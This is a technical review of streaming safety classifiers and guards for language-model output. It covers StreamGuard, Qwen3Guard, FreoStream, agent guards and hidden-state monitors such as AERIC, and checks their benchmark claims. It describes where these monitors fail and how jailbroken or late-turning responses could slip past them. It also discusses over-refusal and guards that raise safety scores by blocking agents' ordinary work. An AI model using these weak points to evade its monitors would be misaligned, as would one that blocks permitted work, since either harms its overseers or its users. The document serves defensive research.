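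A fair test would train the same classifier twice on the same responses, once with final labels and once with rollout targets. *Predict, Don't React* doesn't include this comparison. It leaves out Anthropic's classifier because the system isn't public, but the researchers could have trained their own model on final labels. A version with 32 rollouts from two models did slightly worse than the standard version with 16 from four. This is only weak evidence that noisy targets aren't the main limitation, because the change of models may have hidden any benefit from doubling the number of rollouts.

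### What StreamGuard improved

The table compares the largest StreamGuard model with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Both have about 8 billion parameters. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard, streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six output benchmarks | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Harmful responses stopped on time | 92.6% (753) | 89.9% (731) |
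| Stopped late | 2.5% (20) | 2.2% (18) |
| Missed | 4.9% (40) | 7.9% (64) |
| False positives on XSTest-Response | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The three timing rows come from 813 harmful responses in which annotators marked the earliest unsafe sentence. *Predict, Don't React* counts a stop as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence.

StreamGuard stopped 22 more responses on time than Qwen3Guard because it missed fewer responses, not because it reacted sooner. Of the responses each classifier caught, StreamGuard stopped 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard stopped 97.6%. Missing fewer responses is useful, but one would expect a better forecaster to reduce the number of late stops as well.

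The higher F1 is also difficult to attribute to forecasting. More than half of the average gain comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scored 69.2 and Qwen3Guard 64.6. On HarmBench, StreamGuard scored 1.7 points lower. The two classifiers have different base models and training data. Three of the four datasets in StreamGuard's training data also supply test sets for the comparison, which may have helped it even though the test examples were separate.

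StreamGuard also learned from a strong judge, the full-response Qwen3Guard, which judged its rollouts and reaches an average F1 of 83.6 on the same six benchmarks. Some of StreamGuard's advantage over the streaming version of Qwen3Guard may come from copying this judge, and a classifier trained on the judge's labels without any rollouts might have gained as much.

HaloGuard 2.0, trained on onset labels, also reaches 83.6 with a tenth as many parameters. Its corrective training targeted errors on these same benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show that onset labels are better, but it also gives no reason to think that a classifier needs rollouts to score well.

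The smaller StreamGuard models had similar results, except that the 3-billion-parameter version missed fewer harmful responses than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard (4.8% against 6.3%) but wrongly flagged more safe ones (6.0% against 4.9%). It may have caught more harmful responses partly because it was more likely to stop any response.

SB Intuitions says portability is another advantage. Language models split text into tokens differently, so a token position in one model may have no equivalent in another. StreamGuard's targets are attached to pieces of text, so the researchers could reuse targets prepared for Llama 3 to train classifiers based on Gemma and Qwen models. A one-billion-parameter Gemma classifier missed 3.5% of the 813 harmful responses and stopped 92.3% on time. But onset labels can also be portable. Lenin and colleagues store the onset as a character position and convert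 it to a token position for the model they are training.

### The average ending or the worst one

StreamGuard's developers also tried replacing the mean of the 16 scores with their maximum or minimum. The maximum gives the prefix a high target if any rollout is harmful, while the minimum does so only if all of them are.

| Target | On time | Late | Missed | Average output F1 | False positives on XSTest-Response |
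|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 80.9 | 4.1% |
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 79.0 | 6.8% |

A simple calculation explains the direction of these results. Suppose the judge gives only scores of 0 or 1, and each of 16 independent rollouts has a 10% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

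Under the maximum rule, this opening has an average target of 0.81 instead of 0.10. A classifier that learned these targets would stop both the opening and its safe twin at the usual threshold of 0.5. Any opening with a risk above about 4% would exceed that threshold, whereas under the minimum rule the risk would have to be above about 96%.

The choice of rule therefore depends largely on how cautious the provider wants to be. A threshold of 4% makes sense if delivering a harmful response is about 23 times as bad as a false stop, and a threshold of 50% makes sense if the two are equally bad. A provider could get a similar effect by training on the mean and lowering the threshold to 4%. The score could then still be read as a risk, and the provider could change the threshold later without retraining the classifier.

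The maximum had a higher on-time rate on a test set where every response is harmful, but on WildGuardTest, where most responses are safe, F1 fell from 77.8 to 71.2.

### What the timing test contains

The Qwen Team drew the 813 responses from public datasets and its own collection. It asked annotators to mark sentences because annotators often disagree about individual tokens. It then discarded responses on which they were inconsistent, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but may also have removed many of the difficult cases. With retroactive harm, for example, one annotator may mark the list of suspects and another the final clue.

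The set contains little late harm. According to a footnote in *Predict, Don't React*, annotators marked the first sentence as harmful in 91% of the responses, or about 740 of the 813. Only about 73 responses have a safe sentence before the harm. A classifier that judged only the first sentence, and judged it perfectly, could therefore stop 91% of the responses on time.

StreamGuard's 92.6% is only slightly higher. It stopped about 753 responses on time and failed to do so in about 60. If all 60 failures were among the 73 later cases, it would have stopped only 13 of those on time:

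$$\frac{753 - 740}{73} = \frac{13}{73} \approx 18\%.$$

At the other extreme, all 60 failures could be among the responses with harm in the first sentence, in which case StreamGuard stopped all 73 later cases on time. The published figures are compatible with both extremes, so 18% is a lower bound. Because the 91% is rounded, that bound could be anywhere from about 14% to 22%. The true rate is probably higher, since StreamGuard likely failed on some of the first-sentence cases.

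A high rate of on-time stops in the later cases wouldn't show that the classifier can forecast harm either. A stop counts as on time even if it comes long before the annotated sentence, so a classifier that flagged every response at its second token would score 100%. The set has no matched safe responses to show that such a classifier flags harmless text too.

The Qwen Team used a stricter criterion, which required the first flag to fall within the annotated sentence, and nearly 86% of responses met it. Under the looser criterion, the streaming version stopped between 87.9% and 91.0% of the 813 responses on time, depending on the model size and mode. The difference should come from flags raised before the annotated sentence, which can only happen in the later cases. If both evaluations used the same model, the classifier flagged between about 15 and 41 of the 73 later cases too early. The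 *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't state which model size its 86% refers to, so a more precise estimate isn't possible. But early flags appear to be common in the few responses where they can occur.

These early flags are mistakes for a classifier that should judge only the text so far, such as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. For a forecaster like StreamGuard, an early flag can be correct if similar openings usually end in harm. XSTest-Response provides a partial check because it includes safe responses that sound alarming, but they aren't written to share an opening with a harmful response.

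The Qwen Team also annotated 569 responses that include the model's written reasoning before its answer. The classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these. Long reasoning may contain more late harm than direct answers, but the StreamGuard evaluation uses only the 813 responses without reasoning.

### Would a jailbroken model finish the response the same way?

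Rollout targets are based on what the sampled models would write, which may differ from what a jailbroken model would write. Suppose a jailbreak makes the app's model finish the 120-token opening with a spoiler 90% of the time, but the models that supply the rollouts are less affected and do so only 10% of the time. StreamGuard then learns a risk of 0.10 for an opening whose real risk is 0.90, and lets it pass.

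This objection applies only to the forecast. Once the response contains "the gardener did it", every completed rollout contains the spoiler, whichever model wrote the ending, so the target rises to 1 if the judge works properly. In the worst case, StreamGuard loses its early warning but can still detect harm that has already appeared. That detection could also fail if a safety-trained model ends the rollout with an apology or a refusal, because *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that such wording makes classifiers more lenient wherever it occurs.

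The rollout models receive the original prompt and the opening, so a jailbreak that also works on them will affect their continuations. An opening that already complies with a request may also lead them to keep complying. The mismatch is greatest when an attack works on the provider's model but not on the rollout models.

The Qwen Team's experience suggests that this mismatch could be large. When the team collected harmful responses for training, safety-trained models rarely produced any, so it used base models, which have had no safety training. Rollouts from safety-trained models could understate the risk for the same reason. *Predict, Don't React* says that rollout models should neither refuse too often nor make every generic opening look risky. It names the four models it used but does not say whether they were safety-trained.

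The paper's main response is to sample from several models, so that the targets depend less on the habits of any one of them. Its experiments confirm that these habits matter:

| Source of rollouts | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
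| All four models | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Switching from Llama to Qwen rollouts quadrupled the share of late stops and lowered StreamGuard's on-time rate by almost eight points, about three times its lead over Qwen3Guard. With Qwen rollouts alone, StreamGuard would have had a lower on-time rate than Qwen3Guard, the classifier it was meant to improve on. This is probably because the Qwen model more often gave risky openings a safe ending, which lowered their targets, although the paper doesn't report the targets.

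This experiment is the paper's closest test of the objection, but none of the rollouts came from a model the researchers had deliberately jailbroken. Most of the test responses also turn harmful in the first sentence, where forecasting matters least. The experiment shows that the choice of rollout model changes when the classifier stops a response, but it doesn't show how well the four-model mixture predicts the endings of jailbroken responses.

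A developer could add a model without safety training to the mixture. If that model supplied a quarter of the rollouts, and finished the example opening harmfully 90% of the time while the others did so 10% of the time, the average target would be

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30.$$

At a 20% threshold, the classifier would now stop the jailbroken response. It would also stop the same opening when the app's model was behaving normally, and nine out of ten of those stops would be false. The classifier can avoid these false stops only if something in the prompt or the opening reveals the attack.

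StreamGuard's training data make late harm harder to forecast when the prompt looks harmless. The researchers sampled rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because in their datasets harmful responses occur only after such prompts. Every response to a harmless prompt therefore trains StreamGuard to predict low risk from beginning to end. A jailbreak with an ordinary-looking prompt and a safe opening would resemble those examples until the harm appeared.

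## Does writing out a predicted continuation before judging help?

After a streaming classifier flags a token, FreoStream writes a short prediction of how the response will continue and takes it into account when judging the response. StreamGuard learns from sampled continuations during training but doesn't generate any once deployed.

Wang and colleagues built FreoStream on the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters). The same model, with a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, acts as a verifier. When the streaming classifier flags a token, the verifier receives the prompt and the response so far. It summarises the likely continuation, explains whether the prefix and the continuation together are safe, and gives a verdict. The service blocks the response only if this verdict is also "unsafe".

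Suppose the mystery app has written "Everyone suspects the doctor, but the gardener", and the classifier flags the last word. The verifier can cancel the flag if it predicts that the gardener will find a second letter, or confirm the flag and stop the response if it predicts that the gardener will turn out to be the murderer.

### A second verdict that can only cancel a flag

Let $S$ be 1 if the streaming classifier flags the response and 0 if it doesn't, and let $V$ be 1 if the verifier finds the response unsafe. The service blocks the response when

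$$S \times V = 1.$$

If $S$ is 0, the verifier never runs, so it can't stop harm that the streaming classifier has missed, however good its predictions are. In the response that eliminates five suspects one clue at a time, the verifier might be able to connect the clues, but it runs only if the classifier flags one of them.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems, gives an example of such a two-stage check. The first stage catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 30% of everything else. The second stage confirms 85% of the real problems it receives and 10% of the false alarms. If the two stages' errors are independent, adding the second lowers recall from 90% to 76.5% and the false positive rate from 30% to 3%. When one case in 20 is a real problem, precision rises from 14% to 57%.

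A verifier could still help catch more harm indirectly if a provider lowered the streaming classifier's threshold, so that it flags more harmful responses, and relied on the verifier to cancel the additional false flags. Wang and colleagues don't report testing this.

### What the verifier changed

The researchers tested FreoStream on responses from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-4o, they used 1,348 jailbreak attempts from four test sets and 3,597 responses to sensitive but acceptable prompts. They first removed responses in which the protected model had refused. GPT-5 then judged whether each attack had succeeded and whether each acceptable prompt had been refused.

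FreoStream also trains the streaming classifier further, separately from the verifier. The table shows the results with and without each component, averaged over the test sets.

| Streaming classifier | Verifier | Attack success, GPT-4o | Over-refusal, GPT-4o | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1 | Over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 17.18% | 28.37% | 8.60% | 19.38% |
| Original | yes | 17.10% | 7.11% | 8.73% | 9.30% |
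| Further trained | no | 12.03% | 28.71% | 6.46% | 20.87% |
| Further trained | yes (FreoStream) | 12.51% | 7.20% | 6.35% | 9.37% |

The verifier greatly reduces over-refusal but barely changes attack success, as the blocking rule implies. With GPT-4o, removing the verifier from FreoStream raises over-refusal from 7.20% (about 262 responses) to 28.71% (about 1,064). Successful attacks fall from about 123 to 120, and all three additional blocked attacks come from the WordGame test set.

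With DeepSeek-R1, attacks succeed slightly more often without the verifier. This shouldn't happen, because under the blocking rule, removing the verifier can only lead to more blocking. The difference comes from the DeepInception test set, where 19 of 166 attacks succeeded without the verifier and 17 with it. The most likely explanation is variation between runs or in GPT-5's verdicts. This variation is about as large as the three-attack difference with GPT-4o, so it's unclear from these tests whether the verifier lets any additional attacks through.

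### Does the improvement come from the prediction?

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in over-refusal to the predicted continuation, but their ablation removes the whole verifier, including the explanation and the second verdict. A verifier trained on the same examples to answer only "safe" or "unsafe" might cancel just as many false flags.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a guide to constructing a hypothetical fraud scenario for educational purposes. The verifier classifies the response as safe, cancelling the flag, because the scenario is for educational analysis rather than real fraud. The prompt already states that purpose, so the verifier could have reached that verdict without predicting the continuation.

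A reviewer that doesn't use a forecast has cancelled a similar share of false flags. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired a streaming classifier with YuFeng-XGuard, a separate model that reviews flagged responses and writes out its reasoning. On a jailbreak test, the review raised precision on responses from 95% to 100% and left recall at 86.36%. These percentages fit a test with only 22 harmful responses, in which the review cancelled one false flag. Results on a collection of harmless exchanges are more informative. The review cut the share of those responses that were blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%, or from about 61 responses to 16. It therefore cancelled about 74% of the false flags, compared with about 75% for FreoStream's verifier with GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different data and YuFeng-XGuard may have had the complete response.

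The written explanation may not be necessary either. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared classifiers trained on the same data with and without written reasoning, and found that the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. It cautions that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) suggests that a classifier rarely needs to reason about a response because the evidence of harm is usually in the text. A prefix that ends before the harm begins lacks that evidence, so reasoning could be more useful on prefixes than on complete responses.

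The verifier could also be using a shortcut. Wang and colleagues labelled its 6,240 training examples by source, counting every response from a jailbreak collection as unsafe and every response from a collection of acceptable prompts as safe. Three types of attack supply 86% of the unsafe examples, and one over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench, supplies 84% of the safe ones. A verifier could get most of these right by recognising the kind of prompt. Lenin and colleagues found this weakness in the first version of HaloGuard. Such a shortcut would produce the same pattern of results, with the verifier confirming flags on jailbreaks and cancelling them on ordinary questions.

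The verifier may have learned only to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, and the overlap between training and test data makes this harder to rule out. ReNeLLM and DeepInception attacks appear in both, and one of the over-refusal tests is a harder set from OR-Bench. The verifier also worked on unfamiliar collections, reducing refusals of GPT-4o's responses on MorBench from 142 to 14. What it learned therefore applies beyond the training collections, but it could still be the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Harmful answers to ordinary-looking prompts would be a better test. The training data include 459 unsafe examples from a general collection, BeaverTails, but the published tests have no comparable set.

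### Training on predictions that came true

To create the training examples, Wang and colleagues ran the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard over complete responses and kept those it flagged. They cut each response at the point where it was flagged and asked GPT-4o to summarise the most likely continuation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared this summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded examples where the two didn't match well. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each remaining example, which had to agree with the known label.

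The filter removes bad predictions, but it may also remove many of the responses that turn harmful late. Suppose 100 responses share the opening about the hotel, and ten of them later name the murderer. If the classifier flags something in this opening, GPT-4o will probably predict a harmless continuation every time. The filter would then keep the 90 safe responses and discard the ten with spoilers, because their predictions were wrong. A verifier trained on the remaining 90 would learn that the opening is always safe, although it leads to a spoiler 10% of the time.

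This is an inference from the procedure, since Wang and colleagues don't report what the filter removed. The effect would be smaller where the flag coincides with the onset, because the rest of a harmful passage is easier to predict once it has begun. But the verifier is meant to help with ambiguous prefixes, where a prediction is most likely to fail the check.

Predicting only the most likely continuation also hides the size of the risk. If a prefix has a 30% risk of leading to harm, a summary of its most likely continuation will probably describe a safe ending. But the response should be stopped if a harmful response is four times as bad as a false stop, because the threshold for stopping is then 20%. The verifier might still classify the prefix as unsafe, and the streaming classifier might flag a later token, but the written prediction is evidence for letting the response continue.

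Sampling several predictions could show how uncertain the ending is. FreoStream's verifier writes only one prediction per review, and it isn't clear how much that prediction varies, because the paper reports two different temperatures. The main text gives 1.0, at which repeated reviews of the same prefix can differ, while the appendix gives 0.0, which makes them nearly deterministic.

### Why the training formula changes only the step size

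Wang and colleagues train the streaming classifier further with a method they call Safety-Aligned Optimization, which they say makes it better at detecting jailbreaks. They say the training transfers safety-related knowledge from the verifier's reasoning task to the classifier. With the verifier in place, the training lowers attack success on GPT-4o from 17.10% to 12.51%.

The method uses gradients. A gradient contains one number for each weight in a model, and together these numbers give the direction in which a small change would increase the training error fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers calculate a safety gradient $g_s$ from responses with token-level labels, and a reasoning gradient $g_r$ from the task of writing predictions, explanations and verdicts. The reasoning gradient also contains changes that would only improve the writing, so they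 keep just the part of it that lies along the safety gradient:

$$c = \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad g_{\text{kept}} = c\,g_s$$

The numerator is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The streaming classifier then learns from the safety gradient plus $\lambda$ times the part they kept:

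$$g_s + \lambda c\,g_s = (1+\lambda c)\,g_s$$

The result is a multiple of the original safety gradient. For example, if a model has two weights, the gradients might be $g_s = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (5, 0)$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, $c$ is $15/25 = 0.6$, and the kept part is $(1.8, 2.4)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the value in the experiments, the sum is $(4.8, 6.4)$. This is 1.6 times $g_s$, so the training step is 60% larger but has the same direction.

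At each step, the reasoning task therefore contributes only a single number to the streaming classifier. The formula removes everything that doesn't lie along $g_s$. If the reasoning data could teach the classifier that a certain kind of opening often leads to harm, that information would be lost unless the token labels already pushed the weights in that direction. A negative $c$ makes the step smaller, and with $\lambda = 1$, a $c$ below $-1$ would reverse it, moving the classifier away from its own labels.

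Changing the step size can still affect what the classifier learns over many steps. The researchers trained on one example at a time, and $c$ differs between examples, so examples whose two gradients agree have more influence. The reasoning task could therefore help select useful examples. Calculating a separate $c$ for each layer would also change the overall direction, because some layers would move further than others. The appendix doesn't mention this.

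Wang and colleagues don't describe the obvious control, a classifier trained on the same data with the safety gradient alone. They report that larger and smaller values of $\lambda$ gave worse results, but $\lambda$ changes the size of the steps, much as the learning rate does, so this doesn't show that the reasoning task helped.

Ordinary further training could explain the improvement. The streaming classifier trained on token labels for 6,240 additional responses, 1,900 of them from ReNeLLM and DeepInception attacks, which also appear in the test. However, it didn't simply memorise those types of attack. After the further training, it stopped 42 more attacks on GPT-4o, about half from ReNeLLM and DeepInception and half from EquaCode and WordGame, which weren't in the training data.

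The token labels also have a flaw that may explain why this training didn't reduce false flags. They come from the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, and the researchers had kept only responses that this model flagged. As described, the labels for the 2,948 safe responses therefore include that model's false flags, which the smaller classifier learns to reproduce. Without the verifier, the further training raised over-refusal from 28.37% to 28.71% on GPT-4o and from 19.38% to 20.87% on DeepSeek-R1.

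The researchers use the discarded part of the reasoning gradient to train the verifier's adapter. This training had no visible benefit on GPT-4o, where over-refusal with the verifier is about a quarter of the rate without it, whether or not the verifier was trained this way.

### What the user sees while the verifier writes

The verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens before giving its verdict, and the protected model keeps generating in the meantime. If the app displays that text immediately, the user sees more of the response before the service can block it. With a verifier that writes $n$ tokens at speed $v_{\text{verifier}}$, and a protected model that writes at speed $v_{\text{model}}$, the number of additional tokens is

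$$n \times \frac{v_{\text{model}}}{v_{\text{verifier}}}.$$

If the verifier generates tokens five times as fast as the protected model, the user would see 60 more tokens during a 300-token review and about 205 during a 1,024-token review. Even 60 tokens are more than enough to reveal the harmful detail, and a short response could finish before the verdict arrives.

According to Wang and colleagues, running the review in parallel keeps the total time close to that of the original classifier. They don't measure how much text users see during the review or say whether a service should hold back text until the verdict. The attack success rate doesn't capture this exposure either, because GPT-5 is instructed to classify a blocked response as safe. A response that revealed the murderer and was blocked 60 tokens later could therefore count as a successful defence.

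This matters most for late harm, which the published tests may hardly cover. The researchers built six jailbreak test sets but report results for only four. One of the two they omit, SCP, is the set whose responses begin harmlessly.

### Larger classifiers

Wang and colleagues also applied FreoStream to larger streaming versions of Qwen3Guard. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate fell from 27.71% to 12.97% and the over-refusal rate fell from 13.69% to 9.81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate fell from 17.88% to 7.90% and the over-refusal rate fell from 16.73% to 6.92%.

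The baseline for the 8-billion-parameter version, a 17.88% attack success rate and a 16.73% over-refusal rate, doesn't match the main results. There, the same classifier has attack success rates of 23.95% on GPT-4o and 15.93% on DeepSeek-R1, with over-refusal rates of 11.41% and 11.27%. Averaging the two sets of results doesn't give the baseline either. FreoStream's rates are lower than all of these, but its reduction in over-refusal could be about 4.5 percentage points instead of nearly ten.

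The large improvement in attack success is also surprising at this size. The 8-billion-parameter classifier supplied the token labels for the further training. If the researchers reused those labels to train the same classifier, it was trained on its own judgments, which should mostly have made it more confident in what it already flagged. Training it on safety labels alone would test whether those labels are enough to explain the improvement.

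### Guards that can act on a prediction alone

A guard can raise an alarm itself if it predicts the continuation at every step instead of waiting for a flag. This takes a lot of computation for streamed text. Reviewing a 200-token response at every token, with up to 1,024 tokens per review, could require generating more than 200,000 tokens. Guards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, need far fewer reviews because they can make one prediction per action.

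*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that uses a language model to predict the immediate and long-term effects of each action an agent proposes. The model compares these effects with a list of safety policies. If every proposed action exceeds a risk limit, the guard prompts the agent for a new one and explains the problem. In the paper's example, an agent proposes changing a computer's main Python version, which would fix its current problem but later break other software. The guard can reject this action before any harm occurs.

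*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes VANGUARD, a guard that combines a written forecast with a verdict at every step. The paper also reports the comparisons that are missing for FreoStream. The first three result columns give attack success rates on three benchmarks, and the last gives the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Version | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo |
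|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasting | 9.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% | 52.6% |
| No forecast written in use | 7.8% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 55.7% |
| Written forecast (VANGUARD) | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 68.0% |
| True continuation supplied | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 68.0% |

Learning to forecast seems to help even when the guard doesn't write a forecast, and writing one helps more. On LPS-Bench, the written forecast achieves 80% of the reduction in attack success that the true continuation would provide. Part of this benefit may be an artefact, because a guard trained to judge with a forecast will probably do worse without one.

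Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts both for resembling the real continuation and for leading to correct verdicts. When they rewarded resemblance alone, the guard completed only 35.1% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, fewer than without forecasting. FreoStream's filter also selects predictions by how well they match the real continuation, so it may not select the ones most useful for judging safety.

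Other experiments give more reason to doubt that a forecast helps because of its content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested agents with a guard that could block actions on the basis of its predictions. In office-type tasks, the guard raised the safety scores of all four models. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, the score rose from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the guard's predictions with irrelevant text, the score rose further, to about 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Reversing the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut task completion to 13.7.

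A guard can look effective just by stopping an agent from doing much, because an agent that does little breaks few rules. FreoStream's verifier has the opposite bias because it can only cancel flags, which lets more through. Cancelling flags indiscriminately would also produce a low over-refusal rate, but the verifier confirmed nearly all the flags on jailbreaks, so it must be using some information that distinguishes them from false flags. Giving it predictions written for unrelated responses would test whether that information comes from the forecast. If it still cancelled three quarters of the false flags, the forecast would not be the reason.

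## Does the generating model's internal state show harm before its text does?

To choose each token, a language model computes a hidden state in each layer and a probability for every possible next token, but the user sees only the chosen token. Some monitors also read the hidden states or probabilities, because these might show that a response is becoming harmful while its text still looks safe. Zhao (2026) reports in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that even jailbroken models carry such safety signals while they write.

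### What the internal state can add

The prefix risk depends on which model will write the ending. A classifier that reads only text has to estimate how that model behaves, whereas a hidden state comes from the model itself.

In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations with the same opening, a text classifier that couldn't recognise the 100 jailbreaks gave every conversation a risk of 10%. Something in those 100 prompts changes what the model does, so it must also change the model's hidden states somewhere. A monitor that could detect this difference would put the risk at 90% for the jailbreaks and about 1% for the rest.

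A monitor that reads one layer at the current token could miss information that the model will later use to write harmful text. The last layer's state at token 50 must determine the probabilities for token 51, but it doesn't have to contain a plan for token 121, because the model can attend to the prompt's hidden states when it generates that token.

Internal states also can't predict the random choice of token that separates a matched pair written by the same model.

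Reading hidden states requires access to the model while it runs. Providers have this access to their own models, and Anthropic uses it for its probe-based classifiers, but an outside company can do this only with models whose weights are public. Token probabilities are easier to share. The monitor *ProbGuard 0.6b* reads them, and according to its Hugging Face model card, the monitored model only has to expose its most likely next tokens and their probabilities.

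### Three scores for every token

*AERIC*, published in May 2026, describes a monitor for implicit harm in conversations. The monitor takes a hidden state that the chat model has already computed, from the eighth layer before the end, and compresses it to 128 numbers. Three linear scorers, called heads, compute scores from those numbers. Each head has 128 weights and a constant, so the developers trained only 387 numbers.

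The **risk head** learns whether harm is about to begin. If $o$ is the onset, its label at token $t$ is

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 \le o - t \le 16 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the 200-token response whose spoiler starts at token 121, the formula labels tokens 105 to 121 as 1. As written, it labels the rest of the spoiler as 0, because this head is meant to predict harm rather than detect it afterwards.

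The **support head** learns to recognise safe, supportive or calming responses. Its training data include harmless answers to harmful prompts, and its counterexamples are passages where harm is imminent or has begun. A high support score lowers the overall risk score, so that a careful answer about a distressing subject doesn't set off an alarm.

The **residual head** compares safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. Let $h^{(u)}$ and $h^{(s)}$ be the hidden states of an unsafe and a safe response, and $p$ a summary of their shared prompt. The head applies a linear function $r$ to the difference between state and prompt, and training minimises

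$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - r(h^{(u)} - p) + r(h^{(s)} - p)\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the unsafe response scores at least one point higher than the safe one. Because $r$ is linear with weights $w$, the prompt summary $p$ cancels out, and the loss equals $\max(0,\, 1 - w \cdot (h^{(u)} - h^{(s)}))$. Recognising harmful prompts therefore can't lower this head's loss. But when the head is used, subtracting $p$ shifts every score in a response by the same amount, and the training loss doesn't measure whether that shift is right for the prompt.

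The monitor combines the risk score $f_t$, the support score $c_t$ and the residual score $r_t$, then smooths the result over time:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

The detector raises an alarm when the smoothed score $m_t$ reaches a threshold, which was about 1.39 with Qwen3-8B as the chat model. If the raw score $g_t$ jumped from 0 to 2 and stayed there, $m_t$ would be 0.60, 1.02, 1.31 and 1.52 over the first four tokens, so the alarm would come at the fourth.

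### Trained on explicit harm, tested on implicit harm

The developers trained the risk head on 1,024 responses from FineHarm, where the harm is mostly explicit. They trained the residual head on Anthropic's public conversation data, with matched responses to 981 prompts. They then tested the monitor on 1,094 responses from DiaSafety, where the harm often depends on the conversation, and 550 from Harmful Advice. The table gives the AUC for each.

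| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC with Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC with Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |

Training on explicit harm carried over. The detector, with 387 trained weights, did at least as well as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which has four billion parameters. Its lead was modest, and the confidence intervals overlap.

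However, the developers used the score at the end of each completed response, so these results don't test early warning. The responses also came from existing datasets, not from Qwen3-8B. Its hidden states helped classify that text, much as those of HaloGuard's small language model do, but they couldn't show what Qwen3-8B was going to generate.

The contribution of each head fits this interpretation. On Harmful Advice, the risk head alone reached an AUC of only 0.687. Adding the support head raised it to 0.843, and adding the residual head raised it to 0.858. The risk head is trained to forecast the onset of harm, so it is less useful on a finished response, which has no onset ahead of it.

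### How early are AERIC's alarms?

A second experiment measured alarms while the chat models were writing. It used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 584 from SocialHarmBench, with instructions that discouraged refusals. The developers had used FineHarm to set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of safe responses would trigger it.

| Requests and chat model | AERIC alarm by token 8 | AERIC alarm by token 64 | Qwen3Guard alarm by token 64 | Tokens AERIC withheld on average |
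|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 32.5 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B-it | 34.4% | 46.6% | 32.8% | 23.5 |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 7.2% | 32.8 |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B-it | 67.6% | 73.6% | 29.6% | 41.9 |

AERIC stopped far more responses than Qwen3Guard, and most of them almost immediately. But "withheld" tokens include every token that would have followed the alarm, harmful or not. If the monitor stopped an answer about the novel at token 8 and the spoiler began at token 121, the count would include 112 harmless tokens. If it stopped an answer that would never have become harmful, the count would include the whole rest of that answer.

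Nobody marked where harm begins in these responses, so the lead time between alarm and onset is unknown. The responses also weren't checked for harm, so an alarm on a safe answer counts as coverage too. FineHarm has onset labels, but the paper doesn't use them to report how many tokens before the onset an alarm came.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since neither test set contains harmless requests. The 10% limit held on the FineHarm calibration data, but the rate could change on other datasets as much as the detection rate did. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor flagged 89.8% of harmful FineHarm responses within 16 tokens, compared with 58.8% of responses to HarmBench requests.

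Even if the false alarm rate were really 10%, it would be too high for most services. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 3.66% of responses were harmful. If AERIC caught 64% of those and falsely flagged 10% of the rest, only about one in five of the responses it stopped would be harmful. Limiting false alarms to 5% would help, but on FineHarm this reduced the share of harmful responses caught within 16 tokens from 89.8% to 76.6%. Qwen3Guard ran at its usual setting rather than at the same false alarm rate, so some of AERIC's lead may come from flagging more responses overall.

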